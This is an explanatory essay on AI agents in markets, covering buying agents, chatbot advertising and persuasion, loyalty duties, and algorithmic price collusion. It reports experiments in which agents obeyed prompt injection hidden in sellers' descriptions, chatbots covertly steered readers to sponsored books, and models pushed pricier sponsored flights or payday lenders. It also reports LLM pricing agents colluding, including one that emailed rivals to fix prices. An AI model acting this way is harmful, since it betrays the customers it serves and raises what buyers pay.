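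As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what the model could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. A wider search did not lead to better choices in this market, although the ability to search more widely than people is one argument for using buying agents.

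The agents also accepted offers too quickly. The order of search results had little effect on leading models' choices, but all the models strongly favoured the first business to send an offer. They accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever. Taking a good enough first offer is reasonable when waiting has serious drawbacks, but here it had almost none for the customer, and a better offer that arrived late was unlikely to be accepted. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell. Customers' spending would still influence what businesses do in such a market, but it would reward quick replies that customers had never asked for.

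Some businesses in the experiment cheated by claiming fake awards, making up reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors or hiding commands to the buyer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection. The difference between models suggests that vulnerability to manipulation is easier to fix than the preference for first offers, which even the most resistant models shared.

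### Agents that bargain with real money

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained on the office messaging system for a week without checking with its user. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

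Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. They were all volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, so other people might be less enthusiastic. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had worked out what he liked from a short conversation but did not know what he had, a mistake he would be unlikely to make when shopping for himself.

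Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, and no goods changed hands in these. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

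The bike went to someone who wanted it either way, so the better model moved $27 from the buyer to the seller without matching purchases to preferences any better. But people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each, which suggests that the weaker model missed some trades that would have helped both sides.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out. But these employees may have cared less about a few dollars than about which items they got. Either way, people are unlikely to switch to a better agent if they see nothing wrong with the one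 they have.

Instructions on how to bargain had no clear effect. Some people asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Users' stated limits affected the outcome, but their advice on tactics made little difference compared with the choice of model.

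Model quality also matters when companies buy from each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI agents bargaining over supply contracts with a theoretical benchmark in which both sides act rationally but each has private information. More capable models achieved more of the total gain available from a deal and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off than if it had walked away.

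## AI that changes what people want

A buying agent can misread what its user wants, and an assistant that talks with her may also change what she wants. The idea that spending steers production towards what people want assumes that they already have those wants. If sellers help create the wants, consumers' spending still steers production, but sellers have partly decided what consumers spend their money on.

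### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this assumption in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons give a new craving each morning, for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. Supplying him with shirts would make sense, unless the effort to supply them also created the demons. Galbraith thought producers in rich economies create the wants they satisfy, directly through advertising and indirectly because people want what their neighbours have. He concluded that such countries gain little from more private goods and should spend more on public ones, such as schools and parks. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he added that large firms plan years ahead and then manage demand to fit their plans.

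Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961. He agreed that people learn most of their wants, since the innate ones probably go little further than food, shelter and sex. But he argued that literature is not unimportant just because nobody would want novels if no one had written any. He also denied that any one producer determines what people want. Each producer tries to influence them, but so do its rivals, and friends and teachers have influence too.

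The first part of Hayek's reply seems right, because the origin of a want does not determine how much good satisfying it does. But measuring benefit by purchases is still a problem. Suppose an advert convinces a man who was happy with his cotton shirts that they make him look poor. He would now pay $30 to lose that feeling, and he can do so by buying a silk shirt for $20. By his new preferences, he gains $10, but he is $20 poorer than before he saw the advert and no happier. A woman who discovers novels through a bookshop display also spends $20 on something she had not wanted before. Her purchase looks the same in the sales figures, but she has gained a new pleasure.

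The second part depends on people hearing from many competing sources. Someone who asks one assistant what to buy and follows its advice may hear from only one source.

### Informing, steering and changing tastes

Suppose the lawyer who sleeps badly asks an assistant about coffee. If it tells her that a cup at four in the afternoon could keep her awake at midnight, it informs her. If it praises one café and plays down the others, it steers her choice without changing her tastes. If months of conversation leave her disappointed with ordinary coffee and proud of drinking rare beans, it has changed a lasting preference.

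*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's choices reflect impulse, social pressure and addiction as well as their values. An economist who treats every choice as a preference will therefore count a choice produced by manipulation as something the person wanted. Sales records cannot separate these influences, but experiments can do so better if they look for the right pattern.

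| Kind of influence | What an experiment would find |
| --- | --- |
| Informing | People move towards products that suit them better, and stick with them after hearing the case for the alternatives |
| Steering | People move towards whatever the seller promotes, even if the seller picked it at random, and the effect stops when the promotion does |
| Changing a lasting preference | Weeks later, in another shop and without the AI, people still choose differently from a control group |

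The last test cannot show whether the change was good, since someone who had learned to love novels would pass it too. Edelman and colleagues would ask whether the person endorses the change on reflection. That helps, but a persuasive enough AI could also influence the reflection.

Most commercial evidence fits more than one row of the table. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which generative AI raised the share of online shoppers who bought something by 1 to 22 per cent, while buyers spent about as much as before. Better matching or persuasion could explain this. The law scholars Bartholomew and Becher report that Mastercard credits its shopping assistant with 15 to 20 per cent more conversions than ordinary search, which could have either explanation too.

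### A bookshop with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, provide much clearer evidence of steering. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. They secretly picked one in five of the books at random to be sponsored. Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

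The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
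| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. The sponsored books were no better than the others on average, so information about quality can't explain the jump to 61.2 per cent. At that rate, readers chose a given sponsored book about six times as often as an unsponsored one, compared with about 15 per cent more often on the search page. A publisher in such a market would gain a lot by paying for promotion, whether or not its books were good.

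Labels and a warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Without them, only 22.3 per cent of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, although those who did could usually name the right books. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a small survey of 48 people, in which 64.6 per cent found ads in AI answers unacceptable and some feared hidden ads in particular.

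The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often raised doubts about the unsponsored ones. Criticizing the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. After choosing, they could swap the book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, when the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most evidently did not care much which book they got, which would make them easy to steer. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping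 their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or about a seventh. Someone spending $700 of her own money on a washing machine would probably be harder to persuade. The study covered a single session, so it could not detect a lasting change of taste.

Many models will favour a sponsor even when they don't have to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site, and encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. In more than half of trials, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. The average was 64 per cent for customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent for those who seemed poor. Unlike the accidental biases that agents showed in mock shops,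 this bias is chosen by a company that is paid for it.

### How the main assistants earn money

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that it reached 89 countries. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so OpenAI earns more when people act on the ads they see.

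OpenAI says it labels all ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence the answers. If so, the closest match in the bookshop experiment is the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, and that chatbot had little effect. Later ad formats may come closer to persuasion. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* described plans for ads that let users chat with the advertiser before buying. It also cited an earlier warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy.

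Google sells ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. In October it said it was extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In November one answer contained four sponsored placements, according to *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026). Google is also piloting personal discounts, using its Gemini models to decide when to offer one based on the conversation and the shopper's behaviour (Smith, 2026, *Google says its AI-powered ads helped Aritzia lift online sales by 80%*). Google's separate Gemini app had no ads at the start of the year, and Goldman (2026) reported in January that Google had no current plans to add them.

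Some companies have struggled to sell ads in AI assistants. Smith reports that the AI search company Perplexity began phasing out its ads after a year and a half, and that Amazon's sponsored prompts in its shopping assistant, Rufus, attract little traffic. OpenAI's rival Anthropic mocked ChatGPT's ads in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. This kind of competition supports Hayek's argument, as long as users can tell which assistants take money from sellers.

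### Children and parents

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2026 that economists will no longer be able to take preferences as given if AI becomes far more capable than people. He compared people to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes with pressure or tricks but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She knows far less than they do, so an adult could easily exploit her. She also absorbs her parents' culture, and if they are Christians she will probably believe in God. Adults dealing with AI far more capable than they are might likewise have preferences that are easy to change and that don't serve their interests.

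Kulveit suggests that the law may have to protect adults' minds from some kinds of interference, as it partly does for children. Such a law would be hard to write, as his own example of parents shows. Parents influence their children mostly without lies or threats, so banning those would leave most of that influence in place. A stricter law would abandon the assumption that adults are the best judges of their own welfare, which is half of consumer sovereignty. One reader only partly agreed, pointing out that many societies already have paternalistic rules, often about addiction, and are still mostly liberal.

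Today's AI does not have a parent's power over a child. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials, which found AI about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. Models have improved since then, but the comparison with parents still applies mainly to future AI. It may also make AI companies look too benign, since most parents want their children to do well, while a seller only needs a sale. Children also eventually catch up with their parents, whereas the gap between people and AI could keep widening.

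### An adviser of one's own

An obvious reply to Kulveit is that people could have equally capable AI on their own side. This would make them much harder to cheat, just as having a good lawyer would protect a five-year-old.

Some evidence supports this. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. The ten open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the figure fell to 1.0 per cent. Asking the assistant to act as the user's independent travel adviser reduced it only to 20.1 per cent, and two of the ten models did not improve at all.

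The table worked because price was the main difference between the flights and the user said so. A table would help less with a choice between two novels. The user also has to know to ask for one, and someone in financial distress is unlikely to think of it. In another test, a user in that position asked for help, and the ten open models promoted a payday lender in 95.8 per cent of trials.

A separate adviser should do better than a seller's assistant given new instructions, but not everyone will have a good one. ChatGPT's ad-free plans cost more, so poorer people are more likely to get advice from a service that also sells ads. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice.

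Even a good adviser has a harder time guarding against a slow change of taste. Suppose the lawyer's adviser notices that rare beans are becoming an expensive habit, and it needs a standard for objecting. If it goes by what she wanted last year, it will also discourage her from novels and anything else she might learn to love. If it goes by its own view of what is good for her, it becomes another very capable AI shaping her wants, and Kulveit's comparison applies to it too. So the reply seems to be a strong answer to worries about lies and bad prices, but a weak answer to worries about gradual changes in what people care about.

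The adviser could instead tell her how her spending has changed and who profited, and leave the judgement to her. She would then still have to make some choices herself, which may be good for her. Bartholomew and Becher argue that everyday purchases, such as fair-trade coffee, exercise people's judgement and help shape who they are. If people learn their wants, as Hayek thought, they learn some of them by shopping.

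### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty of loyalty for companies that people trust with their personal data, and lawmakers could extend it to AI assistants. The duty would bar an assistant's provider from taking money to favour a product in the assistant's advice, or from using what people confide to sell them things against their interests.

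The duty would not have to cover every seller. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes a general assistant, which should help the user decide, from a brand's representative, which should help the merchant within legitimate limits. Shoppers have always dealt with sales staff and know that the staff represent the seller. They could less easily tell whom a chatbot represents if ChatGPT and an advertiser's chatbot answered questions in the same window.

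Britain tried something similar with financial advice at the end of 2012, when it banned advisers from taking commission on new retail investments. A review for the regulator two years later found that sales of products that had paid high commissions had fallen. But advisers now had to charge clients openly, and many people with small savings found advice too expensive. Banning payment for recommendations could also reduce the income that helps AI companies fund free access. ChatGPT's ad income in August 2026 was a dollar a year per user, so replacing it would have been cheap, but this will become harder as the business grows.

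A regulator could test for loyalty much as Wu and colleagues did, by offering an assistant two similar flights and checking whether it recommends the more expensive one from a sponsor. Reading the company's instructions to the assistant would not be enough, because the assistant may not fully follow them. When Maier and colleagues added an instruction to serve only the customer, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored option 26 per cent of the time, down from 45 per cent.

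Lina Khan and David Pozen, two American legal scholars, raised a deeper objection to an earlier version of the idea. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the conduct that harms users. A law could put users first, but a company that depends on advertising would be under constant pressure to interpret the duty narrowly. The duty also does not settle what loyalty requires when a user's wants and interests conflict, such as whether a loyal assistant should order the lawyer's four o'clock coffee or try to talk her out of it.

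### Paying sellers for the good they do

A more ambitious repair would change what sellers earn money for. Meaning Labs proposes that people buy through an AI intermediary. In the version Edelman and colleagues develop, the intermediary would bargain for thousands of customers at once and pay suppliers for their measured contribution to those customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. Sellers would no longer profit from creating pointless wants. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed healthy and energetic, but nothing from people who signed up for a year and never came.

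A provider's contribution is hard to measure because some people would have reached the same outcome without it. Suppose two gyms have 100 members each, and the intermediary pays $1,000 for every member who is fit after a year. The first gym recruits athletes and ends up with 90 fit members, but 85 of them would have been fit anyway. The second takes beginners and gets 50 fit, of whom 20 would have managed alone. The first gym earns $90,000 for helping five people, and the second earns $50,000 for helping thirty. To pay for the difference each gym made, the intermediary needs a comparison group, such as applicants picked at random to wait a year. It could do that for a gym, but it could hardly do it for an assistant that people use every day for most of their lives.

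Someone also has to measure the results. Sellers have an interest in good results. Buyers know most about their own lives, but may not know what caused an improvement. An intermediary that buyers pay has better incentives, but its scores would decide which firms survive, so sellers would have a strong incentive to bribe it or buy it. Independent auditors could check a sample of the scores. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure benefits such as social connection in a way that resists manipulation. Meaning Labs has outlined a first trial with 200 people. The closest existing example it gives is health insurance that pays hospitals for keeping people healthy, and it admits that health insurance "doesn't work so well".

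Health care shows how sellers would game the system. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, Dranove and colleagues (2003) found signs that hospitals had begun to choose healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse. Sellers can also change the records. Private Medicare plans in the United States receive more money for patients who look sicker on paper. Geruso and Layton (2020) found that these plans recorded enough extra diagnoses to make patients look 6 to 16 per cent sicker than they would have under the government's own plan.

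AI could also change the standards by which customers judge their lives. Suppose a companion app earns money when users report that their lives are going well by their own values. The app could help them make friends, but it might find it easier to persuade them that friends matter less than they thought. Their scores would rise either way. Galbraith's complaint that sellers create the wants they satisfy applies here too, and in this case the seller also creates the satisfaction score.

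An intermediary could make this harder by recording each customer's values before the service begins and again some time after it ends. But this method would also penalise a service that had changed someone's values for the better. Payment by benefit will probably work best where buyers agree on the goal in advance and someone else can check the result, for example by giving a breath test to people trying to stop smoking.

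## AI that sets prices and plans production

When the villagers wanted more bread, the price of a loaf rose to $1.40, candle makers started baking, and competition among the bakers brought the price back to $1. If pricing software had held every baker's price at $1.40, the villagers' $70 would have bought only 50 loaves a day, no matter how many people were willing to bake. Spending leads to more production only if extra sellers can push the price down.

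### High prices without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests AI systems in a simulated market where four sellers offer slightly different versions of a product that costs $1 to make. If the sellers compete, the price settles at about $1.33, and 98 out of 100 potential customers buy from one of them. A single owner of all four would charge $2.05, and only 76 would buy. Each seller earns about 8 cents per potential customer at the lower price and 20 cents at the higher one.

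When all four sellers charge $2.05, each is tempted to undercut the others. A seller that drops to $1.50 earns 34 cents instead of 20, while its rivals fall to 8 cents each. But if the rivals then cut their prices to the competitive level and the first seller has to follow, all four earn 8 cents from then on. The first seller has gained 14 cents once and loses 12 cents in every later round. Sellers that expect this response keep their prices high without anyone having to propose a deal, which economists call tacit collusion.

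In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms can end up in the same position by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. After each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round),

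where α sets how quickly it learns and δ how much it values future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest score and occasionally tries one at random. Two of these programs, each paying attention only to its own profit, settled well above the competitive price. When one of them cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price.

Economists still disagree about what this result means. Lee cites studies in which prices stayed high because the algorithms had explored too little, so they may never have learned that undercutting was profitable. Other studies found that prices can depend on whether an algorithm also estimates what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge. Buyers pay too much in either case, but high prices that result from poor learning should be easier for a better program to undercut. Q-learning also needs very long training,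 often hundreds of thousands of rounds, which makes it impractical for most shops.

### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, along with data on past prices and its own sales. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not suggest collusion. They still quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

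Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write instructions like the first without intending to collude.

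Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They restarted the simulation at various points with an agent's written plan replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged substantially more. This fear can raise prices, but it probably explains only part of the result, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' own plans contained the words "price war" or "pricing war". The main result also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

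Lee studied what happens when competitors use different models. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 rounds, and Lee ran every combination 20 times. The models were the cheapest that each company offered, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. In the table, 0 per cent means competitive profits and 100 per cent means monopoly profits.

| Models setting the prices | Average price | Profit score |
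| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned little because they usually charged too much, with prices that never settled. In 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers also charged too much, all staying at $3, the price they had happened to start with. Lee's demand formula implies that only about 7 in 100 customers buy at that price, and that each seller earns less than half of what it would under competition. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable, cooperative outcome. Software can therefore keep prices far above cost even when no seller benefits.

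The market with one of each model came closest to competition, which is encouraging if real competitors buy their software from different companies. But Lee compared seven mixed markets, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the multiple comparisons. Mixing Gemini with Claude made things worse, producing the profits closest to monopoly levels.

Gemini kept the price up, charging the most both at the start and after prices settled. When DeepSeek and Claude shared a market with Gemini, they earned more than it did by charging slightly less. A law that punished only the seller leading the price increase would therefore miss those who profited most.

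People seem to weaken these effects when they stay involved. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) found in an experiment that access to a language-model adviser did not significantly raise prices, although nudges to avoid price wars did. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), many people chose to use a pricing algorithm, but they often overrode it or undercut the prices other people's algorithms set. The study found only limited evidence that the algorithm led to collusion. Firms would presumably interfere less if they knew such software was profitable.

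### Petrol stations, flats and Amazon

Real markets also show signs of tacit collusion. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In a 2020 version of the study, they reported that in markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. This looks more like weaker competition than better prediction of demand, which should have helped a lone adopter too.

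Software can also make prices respond faster to demand. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) found this effect in American flats. During the 2008 recession, buildings that used pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings nearby. This is how prices should work when demand falls. In the recovery, buildings that used the software charged higher rents and had more empty flats than similar buildings.

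Higher rents in a recovery could also be a quick response to demand, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods with different numbers of users. Where more buildings used the software, those buildings had higher rents and lower occupancy, which faster pricing alone can't explain. In a further test using ten cities, coordination fitted the data better than competition did for users of the same software, but not for users of different software. They estimate that coordination raised the rent of each of 4.2 million flats by $53 a month, nearly 4 per cent of the average rent in the ten cities. The total is about $2.7 billion a year. They stress that this is not forensic evidence of price fixing. An article in PYMNTS points out that landlords have less to gain from coordination than petrol stations do, because a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a rival's.

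These rents led to a lawsuit against RealPage, the main supplier of the software. Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, reported a settlement that barred landlords from using the software to track one another's confidential data. RealPage also agreed to remove features that limited rent cuts. The settlement may help renters, but it would not affect the agents in Lee's market, which saw only their competitors' public prices.

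Competition law generally depends on finding an agreement between firms, which is hard when each runs its own software. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing program. According to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, the court found that their separate decisions to use it were not enough without other evidence of an agreement. Even one firm's software might raise prices across a market. WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026) describes research by the economist Alexander MacKay on programs that react to competitors in real time. If a shop knows that its rival's program will match any discount within minutes, it has little reason to offer one. At the German petrol stations, a single adopter made no difference to margins, which suggests that this doesn't happen everywhere.

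Collusion can lower prices if sellers collude on advertising bids instead of prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulated sellers whose algorithms chose both a price and a bid for the top advertising spot. When shoppers rarely looked far down the page, the algorithms learned to bid less against each other. This cut the sellers' costs, and prices fell below the competitive level. Data on about 2 million Amazon products fit the prediction, with lower prices where algorithm use was high and searching took shoppers more effort. The data can't show directly that lower bids were the reason, but they suggest that pricing algorithms don't always harm buyers.

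Pricing software is now common well beyond these markets. Using job adverts, the San Francisco Fed (2026) finds that it has spread across many sectors. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that firms that adopted it then had faster growth in sales and markups (the gap between price and cost). Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt it, so some of this growth might have happened anyway.

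### Shops run by an AI

An AI that runs a whole shop also decides what to stock. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that Claude made every key decision and the shop failed to make a profit. According to Anthropic, one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. When employees asked for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, Claude stocked them and sold them at a loss. It also gave discounts to people who asked for them. Claude was quick to supply what people said they wanted, but it gave too little attention to costs and to what customers would pay.

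The shop did better later in 2025, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom still lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give things away.

AI agents with better business skills can create a different problem by colluding on prices. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, also runs a simulated contest between AI-run vending machines. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to make as much money as it could, emailed its competitors and agreed on prices with them. The agents in Lee's market could collude only tacitly because they could not send messages, but agents that run real businesses will usually have email.

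### Hayek on what planners cannot know

If AI can run a shop, it might also plan production for many shops or a whole economy. The classic argument against central planning comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Economists such as Oskar Lange had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Hayek agreed that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one mind knew everyone's preferences and every available resource and technique, but he objected that no single mind ever has this information.

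Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but Hayek was more interested in knowledge "of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts change quickly, and statistics leave them out by lumping together things that differ in location or quality, so a planner who sees only the totals cannot use these facts. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions.

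That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices supply this information in a compact form. If tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, its price rises. Thousands of firms then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices change in turn, and hardly anyone needs to know why tin became scarce.

Prices guide the use of resources well only if they reflect scarcity. If tin sellers use software that keeps prices high instead of competing, a can maker will use less tin even though it is plentiful. Algorithmic pricing therefore somewhat weakens Hayek's case for markets, but it doesn't make planning easier, since a planner would still need local knowledge.

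### Two ways AI could help a planner

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could change this in two ways. First, it could record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data. Second, it could process far more information than a human manager can. If every café manager in a chain wrote down everything she knew, an AI might be able to read it all in time to act on it, while nobody at head office could.

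Their model asks whether head office or the local managers should own a chain's cafés. Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything, and the owner decides whatever they leave out. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort. Let α be the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get without head office if she owned her café. With two cafés, the manager's incentive to work hard is stronger under head office's ownership if

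λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Owning the cafés never weakens head office's own incentives, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. If coordination makes effort 50 per cent more valuable (λ = 1.5) and a manager could get a tenth of its value on their own (α = 0.1), head office should own both cafés.

This reasoning fails if only the manager can use what she knows about her neighbourhood. Head office then gains nothing from owning her café, because it can't run the café well without her, and she has less reason to learn about her customers if she doesn't own it. In the model, local ownership is therefore better, as Hayek would have expected. Once AI has recorded her knowledge, head office can use it, and the argument for central ownership applies again.

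A second formula covers a chain of N cafés whose head office can keep track of only K of them. Central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same values of λ and α, this holds once head office can keep track of 74. As AI raises K, more chains pass the threshold.

Retailing offers some support for the idea that computers could plan an economy. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But this is evidence about planning inside firms. Mrs. Fields still bought its flour at market prices, which a centrally planned economy would not have, and it learned from its customers' purchases whether its plans had worked.

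Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI may struggle with rare situations for which it has little data, and with unusual personal tastes. They also note that signals take time to travel, so a machine on Mars or in a fast-moving market may have to decide for itself. They expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge from head office to local owners. Much of a franchise's hard-to-copy knowledge is about marketing and supply chains, and is held at head office. The franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI gives a restaurant owner good demand forecasts and stock planning, she may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb adds that AI lets individuals do work that once took a department, and that it is spreading quickly, with 40 per cent of American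 adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own economic model allows knowledge to flow outwards, so the disagreement is mostly about which effect is larger. Goldfarb seems right that AI will help many small firms, but this may not spread decisions as widely as it appears. If a thousand independent restaurants ask the same AI model what to charge, they could end up with similar prices and similar mistakes. In Lee's markets with four copies of Claude, the four sellers were also separate but relied on the same model.

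### An economy that runs without workers

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) models an economy in which people do none of the work, including management, but still buy things. The model builds on the work of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who developed linear programming in 1939 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Linear programming is a method for finding the best use of limited resources. Planners could use it, but it also showed that the best plan resembles a market.

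In the model, the only true prices are those people pay for finished goods. An input that consumers never buy gets a *shadow price*, a value worked out from the consumer goods it helps to make. Suppose an economy has 100 plots of land, and each plot yields 2 units of wheat a day. One unit of wheat makes one loaf, and people spend $600 a day on bread. If every plot grows wheat, people get 200 loaves a day at $3 each. A unit of wheat is then worth $3, because it makes one loaf, and the daily use of a plot is worth $6, because it yields two units.

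A plot could instead yield 5 units of computing. If nothing people buy depends on computing, making it would use $6 worth of land to produce something worthless, so none is made.

Computing gains value if it helps make something people want. Suppose one unit of computing raises a plot's harvest from 2 units of wheat to 3. The best plan then uses a sixth of the land for computing and produces 250 loaves, which sell for $2.40 each. The computing has a shadow price of $1.20 a unit, although no consumer buys any.

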